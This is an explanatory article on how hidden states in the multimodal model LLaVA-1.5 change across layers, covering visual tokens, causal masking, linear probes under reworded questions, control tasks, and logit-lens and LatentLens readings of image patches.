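# How hidden states in a multimodal language model change from layer to layer, from image to next token

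## How an image enters a language model and what its layers pass on

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. Given a photograph and a question, it produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most such models combine two existing networks, a vision encoder and a large language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The language model is a stack of layers that turns a sequence of vectors into a prediction of the next token. A small network called the projector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can take as input. Image and text then pass through the same layers.

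After each layer, the model holds one vector, called a hidden state, for every position in its input. Researchers record these hidden states layer by layer to learn how a picture of a dog and the question "What animal is this?" lead to the word "dog". They want to know at what depth the model understands the image, answers the question and chooses the output word. Here, "understands" means that an outside test can use the hidden states to identify what the picture shows.

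The running example is LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with roughly seven billion parameters. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) in April 2023, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented the improved version, LLaVA-1.5, six months later. Although LLaVA-1.5 is far weaker than current models, researchers still use it because they can rebuild it. Its training data, about 1.2 million samples, are public, and even the larger 13-billion-parameter version trains in about a day on eight A100 processors. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) uses LLaVA-1.5-7B in its fine-tuning experiments for these reasons.

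### From pixels to a sequence of vectors

LLaVA-1.5's encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The model's configuration file, Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, lists the dimensions. The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder's 24 layers process the patches together and represent each one as a vector of 1,024 numbers. LLaVA takes these vectors from the second-to-last layer.

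The projector maps each of them to a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of the language model. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix multiplication. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them. This change raised a 7B model's score on the perception benchmark MME from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2 and its accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 46.8% to 47.3%, so the simpler projector had already performed nearly as well. The projector's 576 output vectors are the visual tokens.

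Text enters the language model through a lookup table. The model, an open chat model called Vicuna-7B, has one vector of 4,096 numbers for each of about 32,000 vocabulary entries, and each token of the question is replaced by its vector. Visual tokens go into the same sequence as the text and are vectors of the same length, but at this stage they need not resemble any vector in the table. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, checked this in a LLaVA-style model that they trained themselves. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most patches, even the closest vocabulary entries scored only about 0.1, and these were often fragments of computer code unrelated to the picture.

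The model then receives a single sequence. In LLaVA-1.5's standard prompt, the sequence consists of a label for the user's turn, the 576 visual tokens, the question, and a label that opens the assistant's turn, in that order. Some versions begin with a general instruction, called the system prompt. The image takes up most of the sequence, since a short question adds only a few dozen tokens. The final token of the prompt, called the last position, is the colon that ends the assistant's label. This colon is the same for every image and question, but the model uses its hidden state to predict the first token of the answer.

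### What one layer does to a vector

LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model has 32 layers, and each contains two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update for position *i* at layer *ℓ* in one line:

*h*(*i*, *ℓ*) = *h*(*i*, *ℓ*−1) + *a*(*i*, *ℓ*) + *f*(*i*, *ℓ*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *a* is what attention contributes and *f* is what the feed-forward network contributes. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, normalisation, that comes before each sublayer.)

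Attention is the only part of the model through which one position can affect another, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It computes three shorter vectors from every hidden state: the query, the key and the value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of each position it may read, which gives a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Attention then averages the values with those weights, maps the result back to 4,096 numbers and adds it to the hidden state. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result to the original width.

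The plus signs in the formula mean that each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The state after layer 20 is therefore the original input vector plus everything that the attention and feed-forward networks in those 20 layers have contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and notes that information stays in it unless a later layer removes it. *LF²AR* (2025), on adapting language models to other kinds of input, still uses this description.

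Because all layers write into one stream, it makes sense to compare states at different depths. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that adding each layer's output to the stream creates a common vector space for nearby layers, and cites an earlier finding that swapping two adjacent layers changes little. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) goes further, treating the hidden state of any layer as if it were the last and converting it into vocabulary scores, which is the idea behind the logit lens. However, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) observe in *LATENTLENS* that the logit lens tends to work best in later layers, whose states lie closer to the output. If it returns nonsense at layer 3, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form that the output matrix does not match.

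Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get identical behaviour. In principle, then, no single one of the 4,096 numbers has a meaning of its own. So researchers look at directions, distances and groupings, for instance by training a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the whole vector.

Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation specifies one set of hidden states for the input vectors and one for each layer, which makes 33 sets here. A prompt with 576 visual tokens and 40 text tokens therefore yields 616 × 33 × 4,096 numbers, or about 83 million, for one question about one picture.

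After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's hidden state by the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. This gives every entry a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest setting, the model outputs the most probable token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

### Which positions can read which

These language models predict text from left to right, so each position must not attend to later ones. A causal mask prevents this by setting each position's attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero.

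LLaVA applies the same rule to visual tokens. The top-left patch comes first in the image, so it can attend only to itself and the few text tokens before the image, while the bottom-right patch can attend to all 576 patches. Question tokens can attend to the whole image and the earlier words of the question, and the last position can attend to the entire sequence.

The visual tokens therefore cannot attend to a question placed after them. If the picture stays the same and the question changes from "What animal is this?" to "Is it raining?", every visual token's hidden state stays the same at all 32 layers. *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats these static representations as a defect, but they are also useful to anyone studying the layers. A visual token in such a prompt may encode the information that answers the question, but it cannot mark that information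 as the answer. The model has to pick out the relevant part of the picture at the question tokens or at the last position.

All this depends on the order of the prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA, they placed the image before or after the first question at random. If the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to it, but the question tokens can no longer attend to the image. Wang and colleagues instead changed the mask to let image tokens attend to the question during the second stage of training. Scores on 12 benchmarks rose by 6.2%, averaged over three language models. This is decent evidence that ordinary models perform somewhat worse because of the restriction on image tokens.

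The causal mask among the visual tokens themselves looks less harmful, at least in one narrow test. *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) used attention between visual tokens to decide which of them to discard. Removing the mask from that calculation left performance about the same or slightly better, although the model had never trained without it. Part of the reason may be that the patches have already exchanged information in the vision encoder, where attention runs in both directions. A visual token therefore carries traces of patches that come after it, and its position in the grid is only a rough guide to what it contains. In *DV-SFT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the last word in an image of printed text was already among the words the model scored highest at the fourth token.

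### What training rewards at each position

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector on captioned images. In the second, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 samples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second.

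Both stages use the same objective. At each token of the correct answer, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and training lowers the average penalty. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the standard form of this loss, which sums over answer tokens only. Question tokens and visual tokens contribute nothing to the sum, and individual image patches have no labels, such as one stating that patch 212 should come out as "ear".

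Training still changes visual tokens indirectly, because later text positions attend to them. If a different vector at patch 212 would have made the right answer more probable, training adjusts the projector and the layers to move the vector in that direction. Visual tokens therefore come to hold information that helps predict text.

Nothing that layer 32, the final layer, adds at a visual position reaches a prediction, because attention in layer 32 reads the states from layer 31 and no further layer follows. At visual positions, layer 32 applies the weights that training tuned for text. Even so, when Kim and colleagues converted the final states of visual tokens into words, many of the words fitted the patch, including "tail" and "belly" on a picture of a cat. They describe this translation into words as emerging from supervision on text.

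The layers' processing of visual tokens also improves the model's performance. Kim and colleagues trained versions of their model in which visual tokens skipped attention inside the language model, while text tokens could still attend to them. With a 3B language model, the average score fell from 27.4 to 10.7 on benchmarks of text and chart reading, and from 39.3 to 24.9 on vision-centred benchmarks. With a 7B model, both averages fell by only about 4 points, so results from one model size may not hold for another.

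Visual tokens normally have no labels, so Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of adding some. They labelled visual tokens from document images with the words printed in the corresponding patches, and trained the model to predict those words too. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, the average on three document benchmarks rose from 88.71 with ordinary fine-tuning to 89.01. A text-only model learning to use images from scratch gained a little more, from 74.04 to 74.59 on the same benchmarks and from 58.48 to 59.43 on four others. The gains were small, perhaps because the model already learns most of what these benchmarks require from the indirect signal. But the labels covered only 7% to 31% of the visual tokens, depending on the dataset, so the experiment does not establish how much is lost by leaving visual tokens unlabelled.

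### Three places to measure

Each hidden state belongs to both a layer and a position in the token sequence, and researchers have chosen different positions to study.

Some studies examine the visual tokens, which carry information about the picture from the input onward because the encoder supplies it. The open question is what form that information takes. Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with words in real sentences and found most of the tokens interpretable at every layer they examined, in all 15 models.

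Others study the last position. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained a probe at each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers to identify a dog's breed from the hidden state at that position. Before layer 1, this vector is just the embedding of a colon, which is the same for every image, so any image information a probe finds there in later layers must have arrived through attention. Yu and Lee assign the first four layers to taking in the image and layers 12 to 15 to reaching a decision.

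The question tokens lie between these two in the sequence and are the earliest text in the prompt that can combine the picture with what the user asked. Zhang and colleagues measured the flow of information through them by attention blocking. They cut the links between chosen positions at chosen layers and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell.

Many apparent disagreements in this literature come from comparing results across these places. For example, in a single model, the image can be legible at the visual tokens from the first layer yet have little influence on the last position until the middle layers. The three parts of the opening question also belong to different places. When the image comes first in the prompt, the model can begin understanding the picture at the visual tokens, but it cannot begin answering the question before the question tokens, and its choice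 of the first output word must appear at the last position.

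## Testing each layer with a linear classifier while the question changes

Yu and Lee used their dog-breed probes to find the layers where the image and the question each affect the last position. They trained the probes with one fixed question, then changed the question and recorded at which layers the probes stopped working.

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *W* with one row per class, adds a constant for each class, and chooses the class with the highest score:

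scores = *W h* + *b*

Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, while the language model stays frozen. The probe can only weight and add the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, so high accuracy means that flat boundaries separate the classes at that layer. A larger, nonlinear classifier might work out the breed even where flat boundaries can't separate the classes, so its accuracy would reflect the classifier as much as the layer.

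### Dog breeds and a question about animals

Yu and Lee took photographs of dogs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They paired every training image with the same anchor question, "Does this image show an animal?", and an instruction to answer only yes or no. The answer is always yes, so neither the question nor the answer reveals the breed. They chose breeds over broader categories because breeds are hard to tell apart. A probe that only had to separate animals from other things would stay accurate even if the hidden states moved a fair distance.

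They also discarded any image for which the model did not answer the anchor question with a confident "yes." To have enough test images left, they moved 300 per breed from ImageNet's training set to the test set. For each reworded question, they kept only the images for which the model gave the expected answer to both versions, so a fall in probe accuracy cannot come from the model getting the new question wrong. But the results describe only cases in which the model succeeds, and each rewording may leave a slightly different set of images.

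Yu and Lee trained each layer's probe separately to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

*L*(*ℓ*) = −(1/|*B*|) Σ log *f*ᵧ(*e*(*x*, *ℓ*)), summed over the pairs (*x*, *y*) in *B*

Here *B* is a batch of 16 images with their breeds, *e*(*x*, *ℓ*) is the last position's hidden state for image *x* at layer *ℓ*, and *f*ᵧ is the probability the probe gives the correct breed *y*. A probability of 0.5 for the correct breed adds 0.69 to the sum, and 0.01 adds 4.6. After being trained on the anchor question, the probes stay fixed for all later tests.

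### Three changes to the question

One kind of change alters the question's wording but not its meaning or answer. Yu and Lee replaced "image" with "picture", or "show" with "feature". They reasoned that even these small edits should affect a layer that combines the image with the words of the question, but not a layer that only processes the image.

Another change replaces the concept "animal" with "plane", which keeps the sentence structure but makes the correct answer "no". This is meant to reveal where the model commits to an answer. But Yu and Lee acknowledge that it changes both what the model must look for and the answer it must give.

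Changing the answer format is meant to separate the model's decision from the output token that expresses it. The question about an animal stays the same, but the model must reply with 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. If a layer holds the decision but not yet the token, its hidden state should be similar under both formats. Differences should appear only in later layers, where the model prepares the output token.

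### Results in LLaVA-1.5

In layers 1 to 4, probe accuracy stayed fairly stable when the wording or the concept changed. With the anchor question, accuracy rose slightly over the first two layers. Yu and Lee call this stage visual grounding and conclude that these layers bring in the image but do not yet reflect the text of the question.

After that, wording began to affect accuracy. Changing the verb "show" to "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. The curves separated around layer 14, as accuracy under the new wordings recovered nearly to its level with the anchor question while accuracy with "plane" remained low. Before layer 12, the 1-or-0 format had much the same effect as a change of wording. Accuracy with that format then rose between layers 12 and 15 and declined in the deeper layers.

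Yu and Lee's summary divides the model into visual grounding (layers 1–4), lexical integration (5–11), semantic reasoning (12–15) and answer formatting (16 onward). But the introduction, main results and conclusion all extend integration to layer 13, so layers 12 and 13 fall into both integration and reasoning. In the conclusion, Yu and Lee also describe three stages and treat the split between reasoning and formatting as a refinement.

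The fall of about 40% occurs at layer 13, inside the range that the summary assigns to reasoning. Questions with "show" and "feature" call for the same decision about the same picture. If the hidden state at layer 13 mainly represented that decision, regardless of the question's wording, changing the verb should have had little effect there. It is safer to treat the four ranges as rough regions in a gradual change.

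### Why a fall in accuracy need not mean lost information

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,096. Under the anchor question, every beagle sits at (1, 0) and every poodle at (−1, 0). The probe learns to choose "beagle" whenever the first number is positive. A new wording then adds (2, 0) to every state, which moves the beagles to (3, 0) and the poodles to (1, 0). Now the old probe labels every dog a beagle. With equal numbers of each breed, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance. But the breeds are as far apart as before, and a new probe that chooses "beagle" whenever the first number is above 2 scores 100%.

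Other changes to the same two points give different combinations of scores:

| Effect of the new wording | Beagles | Poodles | Old probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Adds (2, 0) to both | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 50% | 100% |
| Adds (0, 2) to both | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 100% | 100% |
| Moves both to one point | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 50% | 50% |

The old probe scores 50% both when the breeds shift together and when they merge, although only merging destroys the information. It scores 100% after a shift of (0, 2), which moves the states just as far as (2, 0) does. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the states moved in a direction the probe uses, but they can also move without changing the accuracy.

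The same holds for the full 4,096 numbers. If a new wording adds the same vector *v* to every state, the scores become *W*(*h* + *v*) + *b* = (*W h* + *b*) + *W v*. The extra term *W v* does not depend on the picture, so it raises or lowers each breed's score by a fixed amount. Accuracy falls only if these shifts are large enough to change which breed scores highest.

Yu and Lee mostly interpret their drops as changes in representation, which fits this example. The example does rule out the stronger reading that the middle layers discard the breed and later layers recover it. Checking whether information was lost would require training new probes on the reworded questions, which Yu and Lee do not report doing. Rewording the question cannot have removed information from the visual tokens, because they come before it.

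An experiment on a text-only model shows that the two-point example is realistic. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, as it labelled online comments with categories such as toxic, obscene and threatening. They trained probes at the last position of the prompt. With the original prompt, the probes scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers rewrote the instruction, or added vectors trained to improve the model's answers, the same probes scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Probes retrained under the new conditions scored between 0.74 and 0.80, so nearly all of the information was still there.

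Aleksandrov and colleagues also tested a placebo, padding of the same length. It made the model worse at the task and, like the useful changes, lowered the accuracy of the old probes. At layer 6, a single shift common to all comments accounted for 95% of the movement caused by padding, measured in squared distance, and 96% to 98% of the movement caused by the useful changes. This is close to the two-point example, where the common shift accounts for all the movement. By layer 18, the common share had fallen to 48% for padding and 57% to 68% for the useful changes, so the movement depended more on the individual comment deeper in the model.

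The common shift also had little effect on the model's answers. When Aleksandrov and colleagues added it once to the original states at the last position, the task score changed no more than when they added a random vector of the same length. A large shift can therefore break a probe while barely affecting the model's output. LLaVA may differ from Gemma here, but Yu and Lee did not test a comparable placebo, such as adding a few neutral words to the question.

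### Whether early layers really ignore the wording

Stable accuracy in layers 1 to 4 is weak evidence if accuracy there is close to chance. With 100 equally common breeds, guessing would be right 1% of the time. If a probe scored 3% at layer 2, rewording the question could lower its accuracy by only about 2 points, and its curve would look flat whatever happened to the hidden state. Yu and Lee describe the rise over the first two layers as subtle, but their text gives neither the accuracies in these layers nor the number of breeds. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the plotted curves are above chance.

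Results from other models make low accuracy in early layers plausible. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, trained probes on three multimodal models with 13 to 32 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions about shapes, printed words, page layouts and charts. At the last position, accuracy was often low in early layers and rose substantially later. Zhang and colleagues found that image information reaches the question tokens first and the last position afterwards, so an early probe at the last position would have little image information to use. Qwen2-VL is a partial exception. Yu and Lee describe its accuracy in layer 1 as high, and its accuracy under new wordings falls from layer 2.

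Even where early accuracy is well above chance, the breed probe may miss an effect of the wording, as it misses the shift of (0, 2) in the table. A more direct test would train a probe to identify which version of the question the model received. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports a similar test on 14 text models, using 19 system prompts in five categories. A classifier at each layer learned to recognise the category from the change in the hidden state. Accuracy exceeded 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%, where chance was 21%. At many of the same layers, the overall arrangement of the hidden states hardly changed. System prompts differ more than "show" and "feature" do, but the result suggests that early layers carry some trace of a question's wording.

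*VisiPruner* (2025), a paper on speeding up multimodal models by removing visual tokens, gives an account of the early layers that conflicts with Yu and Lee's. It describes shallow layers as interpreting the task within each modality separately, with text and image combining only in the middle layers. Yu and Lee say visual information reaches the last position in layers 1 to 4. Stable probe accuracy cannot settle this disagreement, because accuracy would also be stable if hardly any breed information had arrived yet.

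### From accuracy curves to stages

Yu and Lee infer from changes in accuracy at certain layers that those layers perform a certain function. One difficulty is that hidden states accumulate the outputs of successive layers, so a displacement at layer 13 includes everything that layers 1 to 13 added in response to the new verb. The layer with the lowest accuracy may have contributed little of the displacement.

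The evidence is strongest for the late layers. When the question says "picture" instead of "image", the model outputs the same token as it does for the anchor question, and the classifier's accuracy recovers. The model outputs "no" for the "plane" question and "1" for the numerical format, and in both cases accuracy is low in the late layers. These results fit the idea that late hidden states increasingly depend on the token the model is about to output.

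The separate reasoning stage has less support, since it rests mainly on the rise and fall in accuracy under the 1-or-0 format. Yu and Lee hypothesize that accuracy rises while the two formats share a line of reasoning and falls when the model prepares different tokens. But two overlapping trends could produce the same curve. Suppose that at four successive depths the unfamiliar wording lowers the probe's accuracy by 40, 25, 10 and 0 percentage points, while the different output token lowers it by 0, 5, 15 and 40. The combined loss is 40, 30, 25 and 40 points, so accuracy rises and then falls even though no layer is specialized for reasoning. Probes trained to predict the decision itself, across many questions and both formats, would test the hypothesis more directly.

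Retraining groups of layers can help test whether regions of a probe curve correspond to anything in the model's behaviour. Kawasaki and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, at the two points where probe accuracy rose most sharply. They then trained each group of layers separately on the same four tasks. The model originally answered 68.0% of the questions about colours and shapes correctly. Training only the middle group raised this to 93.2%, while training only the lower group gave 65.8% and only the upper group 68.6%. Training the middle group also gave the best results on the other three tasks. This supports the idea that the middle layers matter for using visual information, but the middle group had 31 layers, compared with 13 in the lower group and 20 in the upper one, so some of its advantage may come from having more parameters to train.

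### Whether the model uses the breed

Yu and Lee asked whether the picture shows an animal so that the question would not reveal the dog's breed. But their probes track the breed, which the model does not need in order to answer. A stage called "semantic reasoning" should concern how the model determines whether the picture shows an animal. The probes can detect that process only indirectly, when it changes the hidden states that also encode the breed.

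Probes can read information from a network even when that information doesn't help with the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small text networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified tense in new sentences with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 81.1% when the same network was trained on sentences of mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers trained a network of this type from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense dropped from 78.3% to 62.9%. LLaVA's vision encoder could similarly supply breed information that later layers carry without using.

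Later work on language models supports this. *When Context Changes* (2026) used dialogues in which a value changes several times and the model must report the current one. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states identified the current value with 91.2% accuracy. Even when the model wrongly gave an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%, so the hidden state still contained the correct value.

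*The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) reports a similar gap with images, in a test of how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B classifies plants and birds at levels from broad groups down to species. Probes on the averaged visual tokens classified birds much better than the model's own answers did at every level. For plants, where the finest level has 4,271 classes, the probe reached 65%. Kawasaki and colleagues' probes on averaged visual tokens, however, stayed near chance (50%). The two results are compatible because a species is a property of the picture alone, whereas the answer to "Is the background black?" also depends on the question, which comes after the visual tokens.

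A probe can outscore the model's own answers even when the model uses the information in its hidden states, because the probe was trained on the task and the model may not have been. Kawasaki and colleagues' best probe for colours and shapes scored 92.8%, nearly 25 points above the model's answers without training on the task. After they trained all the model's layers on the same task, the gap shrank to 4.3 points. For recognising printed words it shrank less, from 25.4 points to 16.3, so the model's lack of training on the task explains only part of the gap.

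### Control tasks

A probe may also score well by learning a shortcut. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this using ELMo, an early text model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, the same one everywhere the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

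Their linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was hardly better at parts of speech but far better at memorising the control task, which supports Yu and Lee's choice of linear probes.

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe without showing much about how the layer represents grammar. Differences in accuracy between a multimodal model's layers could likewise partly reflect how easily a probe can use some feature other than the one being tested.

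Later researchers have criticised and adapted control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels attached to words are not independent of the hidden states, because those states encode each word's identity. High control accuracy may therefore come from the representation as well as the probe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for interpreting accuracy.

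*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when transferred to another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this shortcut, one control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among them. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases at the main layers studied.

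Yu and Lee report no control task. A useful one would test for a likely shortcut. For example, sled dogs often appear in snow, so a probe might identify them partly from the background. Testing it on sled dogs photographed indoors would show how much it relies on the background. Shuffling the breed labels would add little, because a probe cannot predict random labels for unseen images better than chance.

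### The same test in two other models

Yu and Lee repeated the experiment with LLaVA-Next-LLaMA-3-8B, which represents an image with about four times as many visual tokens as LLaVA-1.5. It was also trained on more instruction data, and its language model was trained on different text, but Yu and Lee treat the language model's architecture as the same. The accuracy curves for the two models looked similar. Accuracy fell in the middle layers when the wording changed and recovered in later layers, and it peaked in layers 10 to 15 under the 1-or-0 format.

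Qwen2-VL-7B, which uses a language model from a different family, showed the same order of changes at different depths:

| Stage in Yu and Lee's account | LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Lexical integration | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Semantic reasoning | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer formatting | 16–32 | 21–28 |

The first two stages together take up 11 layers in LLaVA-1.5 and 10 in Qwen2-VL. The models differ mainly in the supposed reasoning stage, which covers an eighth of LLaVA-1.5's layers and more than a third of Qwen2-VL's.

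Yu and Lee attribute this difference to the language model's architecture, arguing that the changes to visual tokens and training data in LLaVA-Next had little effect on the curves. But Qwen2-VL also differs in its vision encoder, its tokeniser, the text it was trained on and the way it handles image resolution. LLaVA-Next provides only one alternative set of training data and one alternative way of dividing up images, and other choices might have moved the boundaries. The comparison includes only one model from outside the LLaVA family, so it cannot separate these causes.

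Yu and Lee studied only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, because of limited computing resources, and they warn that designs combining image and text elsewhere in the model may not show the same stages. They also say that the size of visual tokens, the training objectives, and whether the vision encoder stays frozen could shift or blur the boundaries between stages. Several of these factors differ between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the language model. A better test would be to train Vicuna and a Qwen model of similar size with the same vision encoder, projector design and image data, then run the same probes on both, although the two language models would still differ in their text training.

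## Reading visual tokens as words at each layer

Probes can only test for properties that someone has labelled in advance, such as dog breeds, but methods called lenses need no such labels. A lens compares a hidden state with vectors that stand for words and lists the closest matches. Researchers mostly apply lenses to visual tokens, for example to look for the layer at which an image patch showing a dog starts to match "dog". The three main lenses give very different depths for that layer.

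### One calculation, three sets of reference vectors

In a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens for GPT-2, a text model. The logit lens applies the model's output step to a hidden state from any layer:

score(*w*) = *u*(*w*) · norm(*h*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, norm is the model's final normalisation, and *u*(*w*) is the row of the output matrix for word *w*. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results.

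Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this leaves out. Every layer adds to the vector it receives, so the model's real final score is

final score(*w*) = *u*(*w*) · norm(*h* + everything the later layers add)

The logit lens treats whatever the remaining layers would add to the hidden state as zero. It is exact after the last layer, but it can be very inaccurate when many layers remain.

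Input-embedding lookup uses the table through which text enters the model. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, compute the cosine similarity between *h* and *e*(*w*), the input vector for word *w*:

score(*w*) = *h* · *e*(*w*) / (|*h*| |*e*(*w*)|)

They chose the input table to separate the meanings that the encoder and projector supply from those that the language model adds.

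Neither table contains a word in context, which is why Krojer and colleagues developed LatentLens. They ran a large set of captions through the language model and stored the hidden states of the words at several layers. LatentLens scores a visual token against each stored state:

score(*w*, *s*, *k*) = *h* · *r*(*w*, *s*, *k*) / (|*h*| |*r*(*w*, *s*, *k*)|)

Here *r*(*w*, *s*, *k*) is the hidden state of word *w* in caption *s* after layer *k*. A patch of a clock tower might match "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

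All three lenses score the hidden state against every reference vector, keep the highest few and return the words attached to them. The meaning of a match depends on where the reference vectors come from:

| Lens | Reference vectors | What a match means |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One per vocabulary entry, from the output matrix | The state favours this word as the next output |
| Input-embedding lookup | One per vocabulary entry, from the input table | The state resembles this word before any layer has processed it |
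| LatentLens | Many per word, from captions at several layers | The state resembles this word as used in this caption |

The scoring also differs slightly, because an inner product can give longer reference vectors higher scores, while cosine similarity does not depend on length. For the hidden state (1, 2), the reference (1, 2) has an inner product of 5 and a cosine of 1. The reference (4, 2) has an inner product of 8 and a cosine of 0.8, so the two scores rank the references in opposite orders.

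### The picture in 2024

Early results with the logit lens suggested that visual tokens become meaningful only in late layers. In *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024) studied LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, an earlier model that selects image features to suit the instruction. They took 400 images from each of two captioned datasets, decoded the visual tokens into words at every layer, and measured recall, the share of caption words that appeared among the decoded words. Recall rose from 0.1 at layer 10 to 0.39 at layer 32, then fell.

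Wei and colleagues do not say which model this curve comes from. It cannot be LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has only 32 layers. They list testing only one model as a limitation and name LLaVA among the models still to be included, which suggests that the curve comes from a larger version of InstructBLIP.

They matched the curve to four phases, which they had defined with a different measure, the average cosine similarity between visual and text tokens at each layer:

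1. **Alignment:** similarity rises in the first few layers.
2. **Intra-modal encoding:** similarity dips, roughly from layer 3 to layer 10, while image and text are each processed separately.
3. **Inter-modal encoding:** similarity rises again as the two combine.
4. **Output preparation:** similarity falls in the last layers.

Wei and colleagues speculate that recall falls because the language model encodes the image's meaning in the middle layers and then prepares its output. But the drop only means that fewer caption words reach the top of the ranking, and they may still be present further down. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the logit lens at layers 26 to 28 and found that many patches decoded as commas, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a component that the visual tokens shared with text in general, patches decoded as words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and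 "deck". These are selected examples, but they show that a visual token can keep its content even when function words rank above it.

The rising similarity in the third phase is also ambiguous. In LLaVA's usual prompt, visual tokens cannot attend to the question, so they cannot be taking in information from it. Similarity could rise because the question tokens take in information from the image, or because the layers shift both kinds of token in a common direction.

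### Token maps

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, used the logit lens to build token maps. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, each map is a 24-by-24 grid in which each cell holds the top-scoring word for its image patch. To choose a layer, they measured the share of visual tokens across 500 images that decoded to the name of a labelled object. This share peaked at layer 25 of 32.

In the map for a photograph of a bear on a log, "bear" fills much of the animal's outline, with "rock", "logs" and "water" around it. Many other cells contain "in" or punctuation, which Li and colleagues regard as meaningless. Even so, they found that checking whether an object's name or a synonym appeared anywhere in the map worked almost as well as asking the model whether the object was in the picture.

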